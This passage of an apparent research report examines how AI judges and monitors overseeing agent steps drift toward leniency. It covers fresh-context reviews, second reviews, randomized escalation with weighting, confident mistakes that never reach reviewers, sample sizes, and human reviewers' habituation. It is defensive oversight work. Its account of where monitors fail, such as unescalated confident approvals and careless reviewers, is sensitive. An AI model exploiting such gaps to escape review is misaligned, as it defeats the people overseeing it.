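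The same-session reviewer also showed no sign of leniency in these figures. It reported 5.6 faults per piece, against 4.5 in a new session, whereas a reviewer that went easy on its own work should report fewer. About 1.4 of the reported faults were planted errors in either case, and the extra reports were false alarms.

The experiment may have been a poor test of leniency, though. A later paper that reuses the data, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), explains that the model planted the errors in separate sessions. A model may be more lenient toward mistakes it makes while writing than toward planted ones. Same-session reviews were also in Korean, while new-session reviews were in English. The matching program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have undercounted the errors that new-session reviews found.

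The coding test of self-attribution bias therefore remains the stronger evidence for using a fresh context. In that test, GPT-5 was best at telling working patches from faulty ones when it judged them in a fresh context.

A review in a fresh context does not always cost more than one in the original session. Song estimates that a new review session processes about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 in a typical production session. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has already processed, the two reviews cost about the same. A fresh context costs more for a monitor that needs most of the transcript, because the provider has to process the transcript again when its format changes.

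### A second review and a second model

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether a second fresh review helps if the first misses most errors. The study used the same 30 pieces, this time with nearly all reviews in Korean. The results below combine the faults reported in both rounds.

| Reviews | Planted errors found, out of 5 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
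| A second, given the first reviewer's questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| A second, given the questions and an author's answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| A second, given only the piece | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

The F1 scores are higher than in the first experiment because Song improved the matching program, so they should be compared only within the table. With questions and answers, the second round found 0.37 new errors per piece and added 3.24 false alarms, about nine for each new error.

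According to Song, a reviewer in a later round is under pressure to find something new and invents faults once the real ones run out. That cannot explain the last row, where the second reviewer was given no information about the first round and still added the most false alarms. Combining two imperfect lists is enough to produce the result. The scoring also penalises duplicates when the same error appears on both lists. Without that penalty, the average counts imply an F1 of about 0.41 for one review and 0.35 for two independent ones, so one review still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

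A monitor that blocks a step whenever either of two reviews objects will catch more bad steps but also reject more good ones. This stricter rule can offset leniency, but it does not make the evaluator better at telling good steps from bad ones.

Adding a review by a different model may catch more errors than adding a second review by the same model. In the later paper, one fresh review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

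Starting a new session had little effect on which errors Claude found. Of the errors that appeared in either a same-session or a new-session review, 59.9% appeared in both. The overlap was 52.2% between two new-session reviews and 46.1% between Claude and GPT-5.4.

### What the judge still needs to see

An evaluator whose fresh context includes too little history can miss faults that are visible only across several steps. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, give examples from customer service: an agent asks for information the customer has already supplied, or contradicts a promise it made earlier. Similarly, a monitor that sees only a $240 hotel booking cannot know that it exceeds the $200 limit the user set fifty steps earlier.

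The judge's input should therefore include the user's instructions, the trusted records and the results of earlier actions that are relevant to the current one. It can leave out the judge's earlier verdicts, and it should mark the agent's own reports as unverified. Deciding which facts are relevant also takes judgment, and if a model does this, as in the ledger method, the final judge won't see any relevant facts that the model leaves out.

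In Song's first experiment, reviewers who also saw the original request did somewhat worse than those who saw only the finished piece, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057). Hiding the user's request from a monitor on that basis would be a mistake. Most of Song's planted errors were wrong regardless of the request, but a monitor can't tell that a payment went to the wrong friend without knowing whom the user asked to pay.

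### Mixed order

Shuffling works well for a batch of unrelated items, such as a hundred forum comments. As with the research proposals described earlier, it evens out the influence of neighbouring items over many batches. A Williams square or a fitted statistical model can improve on shuffling.

Even with these measures, a comment that happens to follow three excellent ones still gets a verdict influenced by them. In Temkit's alternating sequence of good and bad items, judges still answered differently than when they saw each item alone. Where individual verdicts matter, judging each item in a separate call is better.

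The steps of a task can't be shuffled because later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, deleting an original file is reasonable after the agent has copied it to a backup, but a judge that saw the deletion first would have good reason to reject it. A live monitor also has to judge each step before the next one exists.

Someone auditing finished runs can review steps in random order, such as step 31 of one run and then step 4 of another, as long as each step comes with the preceding record in its original order. This keeps any drift in the auditor's judgments from being mistaken for drift in the monitor's, though it doesn't change what the monitor did.

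### How randomized escalation works

*Randomized escalation* sends a random sample of a judge's decisions to an independent reviewer, whatever the judge decided. It can detect drift even when nobody knows the cause. The procedure has five parts.

1. Choose a sampling rate, such as 5% of all decisions. The rate can differ between early and late steps, but it has to be known for each.
2. Let the software draw the sample at random, without regard to the verdict and in a way that the agent cannot predict.
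3. Give the reviewer the step and its evidence but not the verdict. In the content-moderation test described earlier, GPT-4.1 corrected about half as many mistakes when it could see the old label.
4. Record the step number, the length of the transcript and the mix of earlier verdicts.
5. Weight each result by the inverse of its sampling probability.

The weighting matters whenever the review rates differ. Suppose a monitor approves 10,000 early steps and 2,000 late ones, and reviewers check 2% of the early approvals and 10% of the late ones, or 200 of each. They find 8 early mistakes and 16 late ones, so the raw error rate is 24 in 400, or 6%. But each reviewed early approval represents 50 approvals and each late one represents 10, so the estimated number of mistakes is 8 × 50 + 16 × 10 = 560 out of 12,000, or 4.7%.

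Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, combines this weighting with the judge's own ratings to reduce the amount of human work. The judge rates every item, people rate a random sample, and the weighted differences between the two correct the judge's average:

estimate = average judge rating + average of [(human rating − judge rating) ÷ sampling probability, or 0 if no person rated the item]

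Both averages cover all the items. The correction works even if the judge is poor, because the sampling probabilities are known, but a good judge makes the estimate more precise. If the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variation in human ratings, 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge ratings give an estimate as precise as 200 human ratings alone.

This saving disappears when the aim is to find mistakes among *approved* steps and the judge outputs only yes or no. Approved steps all have the same verdict, so it can't help identify which ones are wrong. A graded suspicion score could still help.

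The sample should include both approved and rejected steps. Reviewing approvals alone gives the *false-approval rate*, the share of approved steps that are faulty, which can rise without any change in the monitor. Suppose 10% of steps are faulty, and the monitor catches 66% of them and rejects 10% of sound steps. Its false-approval rate is then 4%. That rate would double to 8% if the monitor caught only 30% of faulty steps, or if its standard stayed the same and faulty steps rose from 10% to 19% of all steps. Reviewing some rejections shows how many faults the monitor is still catching, which distinguishes these two explanations.

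Selection also remains a problem, because a random sample of late steps represents only the runs that got that far. To help with this at little extra expense, the software could also ask the original judge for a new verdict on each sampled step, in a fresh context with the same evidence but none of its earlier verdicts. If the fresh context leads the judge to reject many late steps that it approved during the run, and there is no such gap for early steps, the difficulty of the late steps cannot explain the gap.

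### Confident mistakes

Many systems escalate a decision only when the judge is unsure or the stakes are high. Microsoft has argued for this approach to human review of agents' actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It corrects mistakes efficiently but misses the ones the judge makes with confidence.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured how many such mistakes there are. They tested JEV, a cheap model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text, on choosing the better of two answers. Accepting JEV's confident verdicts and sending the other 31% to GPT-6 Astra was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than using GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost.

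The table shows the share of each model's mistakes that it made with a stated confidence of at least 0.9, on an ordinary set of comparisons (RewardBench) and a harder one (JudgeBench).

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

With a cut-off of 0.9, none of these mistakes would reach a reviewer. They make up more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes. If a monitor drifted toward *confident* approval late in a task, it would send fewer of its mistakes for review, and the shrinking review queue would look like an improvement.

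Stated confidence can also be nearly useless as a guide to accuracy. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra predict the rolls of 500 weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 90.9 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the weighting and 0.4 when it gave a weak hint, but its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases. Asking for help on the low-confidence dice did no better than asking for help on dice picked at random. Lail cautions that dice are a poor test of how much escalation can help, because chance variation hides the differences between methods.

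A developer can instead calibrate the cut-off on examples with human labels. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit with high probability. This guarantee applies only to cases that resemble the calibration examples. If those all came from the start of a task, the error rate may exceed the limit at step 40.

More data on the uncertain cases cannot fill this gap. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) proves a version of this for companies testing product changes. The company releases a change if an automatic evaluation strongly favours it, drops the change if the evaluation is strongly negative, and runs an experiment on real users only when the result falls in between. The results of those experiments are compatible with any share of the changes released without an experiment being harmful, from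 none to all. Schultzberg proposes running experiments on a random fraction of the changes that the company would otherwise release untested.

The same reasoning applies to a monitor. If reviewers see only its uncertain verdicts, they can't put a limit on the error rate among its confident approvals without assuming that errors in the two groups are related. Random escalation works well alongside escalation by uncertainty. A system can escalate every uncertain verdict and a random 2% of the rest, then count each uncertain verdict once and each sampled confident one 50 times in the final estimate.

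A reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the judge will confirm them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined the most confident errors of JEV and a similar model, Perplexity's Decider. Three other language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on JEV's errors and 86.5% of those on the Decider's, compared with the roughly half expected if errors were independent. In some of these cases, the human labels may be wrong instead. Even so, a second language model is a much weaker check than an independent reviewer would be, so some of the sample should go to people or automated tests.

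### How many reviews it takes

If 5% of steps are randomly sent for review, a reviewer has a 40% chance of seeing at least one of ten wrongly approved steps in a run (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the reviewer recognises only 80% of faulty steps, the chance of catching at least one falls to 34%. If a run has only one wrong approval, and it lets the agent delete a database, the chance that a reviewer sees that step is 5%. Randomized escalation is therefore a poor safeguard against rare disasters, and high-stakes actions need a rule that sends all of them for review.

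Finding at least one failure across many runs takes little work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure when 25% of the audited work would fail. By the same formula, it takes 113 audits to have the same chance of finding a false approval when the false-approval rate is 4%. The paper also recommends that a share of audits be random so that auditors can track trends.

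Measuring a change in the false-approval rate takes far more data. Suppose the rate is 4% early in a task and 8% late. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, reviewers must examine about 550 approvals from each part of the task. If they sample 2% of approvals, they need about 27,500 approved steps from each part, or 2,750 runs if each run contributes ten early approvals and ten late ones. Sampling 5% would require 1,100 runs, with the same number of reviews.

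Approvals from the same run tend to resemble each other, so a study normally needs more of them. At 2% sampling, this hardly matters, because two of a run's ten late approvals seldom end up in the sample together. Even if all ten were right or wrong together, the required number of approvals would rise by only 18%.

Reviewer errors matter more. Suppose the reviewer recognises 80% of faulty steps and wrongly objects to 3% of sound ones. True rates of 4% and 8% then appear as 6.1% and 9.2%. The difference shrinks from 4 percentage points to 3.1, and detecting it takes about 1,160 reviews in each group, more than twice as many as with a perfect reviewer.

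A busy system can reach these numbers within days, but a small one may never do so. Developers of a small system would learn more from a controlled test that places the same faulty step early in some prepared runs and late in others.

Sampling measures drift and corrects the sampled cases, but it doesn't change the judge's threshold. With a perfect reviewer and a 5% sampling rate, a false-approval rate of 8% falls only to 7.6%. To reduce it further, the developer has to act on the finding, for example by moving each decision to a fresh context, changing the instructions or lowering the suspicion score at which the monitor blocks late steps. Continued sampling then shows whether the change worked.

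### The nearest system in use

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a trial of randomized escalation on a judge that reviews successive steps of a task. The closest practice is a system at Meta, described by Luo and Gao, for evaluating agents that talk to businesses' customers.

For each sampled conversation, language model judges and a human reviewer assign labels independently. The label is final if they agree; otherwise, a second reviewer sees both labels and the judges' reasoning, and decides. Top annotators audit a sample of the decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them. The company uses the findings to correct labels, rewrite guidelines or improve the judges.

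The judges had been in use for over a year, and the usual checks on each component looked acceptable, but the first audit exposed a serious failure that nobody had noticed. Their J for detecting cases where the agent could have helped and didn't was −0.022, no better than guessing. It rose to 0.22, 0.33 and 0.55 over three later audits. For cases where the business had not supplied the necessary information, J rose from 0.30 to 0.69.

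We can't tell how much of the improvement came from auditing, because Luo and Gao changed the guidelines, the judges, the reviewers' training and the audit sample during the same period and had no comparison group. The improvement also stopped. In one agent's continuous record, the scores stayed roughly flat for the last ten weeks, and one judge's score lost about two fifths of its earlier gain.

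Combined labels from people and judges were more accurate than labels from either alone. On whether one agent had completed the customer's task, the judges' labels were 75.6% accurate, the human labels 67.9% and the combined labels 82.1%. For another agent, the judges' labels and the human labels were each 75.0% accurate, and the combined labels 81.7%. Luo and Gao report no margins of error.

The system differs from randomized escalation in two relevant ways. When a judge and a reviewer make the same mistake, they agree, so the mistake goes undetected unless it falls in the audit sample. Each conversation also gets one overall set of labels, which can't show whether a judge's standard changes between the fifth step and the fiftieth.

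From a late point in the record onward, the human labels always matched the audit's labels. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy after that point as unmeasurable rather than perfect. Complete agreement between a reviewer and an auditor may mean that one of them has stopped checking independently.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

Human reviewers who check evaluators for growing leniency may grow more lenient themselves. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents wrote for public software projects. The reviews came from 400 people over about seven months, and each person had reviewed at least ten changes. A review could approve the change, request revisions or only leave comments.

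The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while requests for revisions fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. A smaller increase is to be expected when comparing halves rather than the first and last tenths. About 52% of the reviewers approved more in their late half, 28% approved less, and the rest did not change.

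Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations.

- **The calendar.** For each reviewer, they estimated the effects of experience and date together. Experience had the larger effect, and the date had almost none.
- **Easier changes.** The typical size of the agents' code changes stayed the same.
- **General leniency.** Approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.
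- **One improving agent.** Among people who had reviewed several agents, approval rose by a similar amount for Copilot, Devin and Codex.

These checks make general leniency unlikely, but they do not rule out the possibility that the agents' code improved. Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' work, and developers updated the agents during the study. If most agents improved while human programmers did not, approval would have risen for the agents alone, as it did. The size of a change is also a poor measure of its quality. The calendar check is weak because a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and the median reviewer made only 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating the two.

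Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling by 22%. Those whose approval rates rose the most tended to reduce their comments the most. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of habituation, in which people stop looking closely after many good experiences. But better code also needs fewer comments, so an improvement in the agents would produce the same pattern.

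The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Most of that may be time in a queue, so it does not measure how long people spent reading.

People can approve more actions without supervising less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an Anthropic finding that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often.

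Whatever causes the trend, randomized escalation creates the conditions in which habituation is most likely. If the monitor's false-approval rate is 4%, 96 of every 100 approvals the reviewer sees are correct. A reviewer who becomes careless will confirm the monitor's mistakes, and the monitor's measured error rate will fall.

To protect the measurement, developers can mix early and late steps from many runs in each reviewer's queue, so that a period of careless reviewing affects both groups equally. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long streaks of approvals. Meta's system inserts cases with known answers into the queue without announcing them. For a monitor, developers could plant realistic faults in some steps, which would also make faults less rare for the reviewer. If a reviewer catches about 80% of the planted faults, around 60 such steps are enough to estimate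 that person's catch rate to within ten percentage points.
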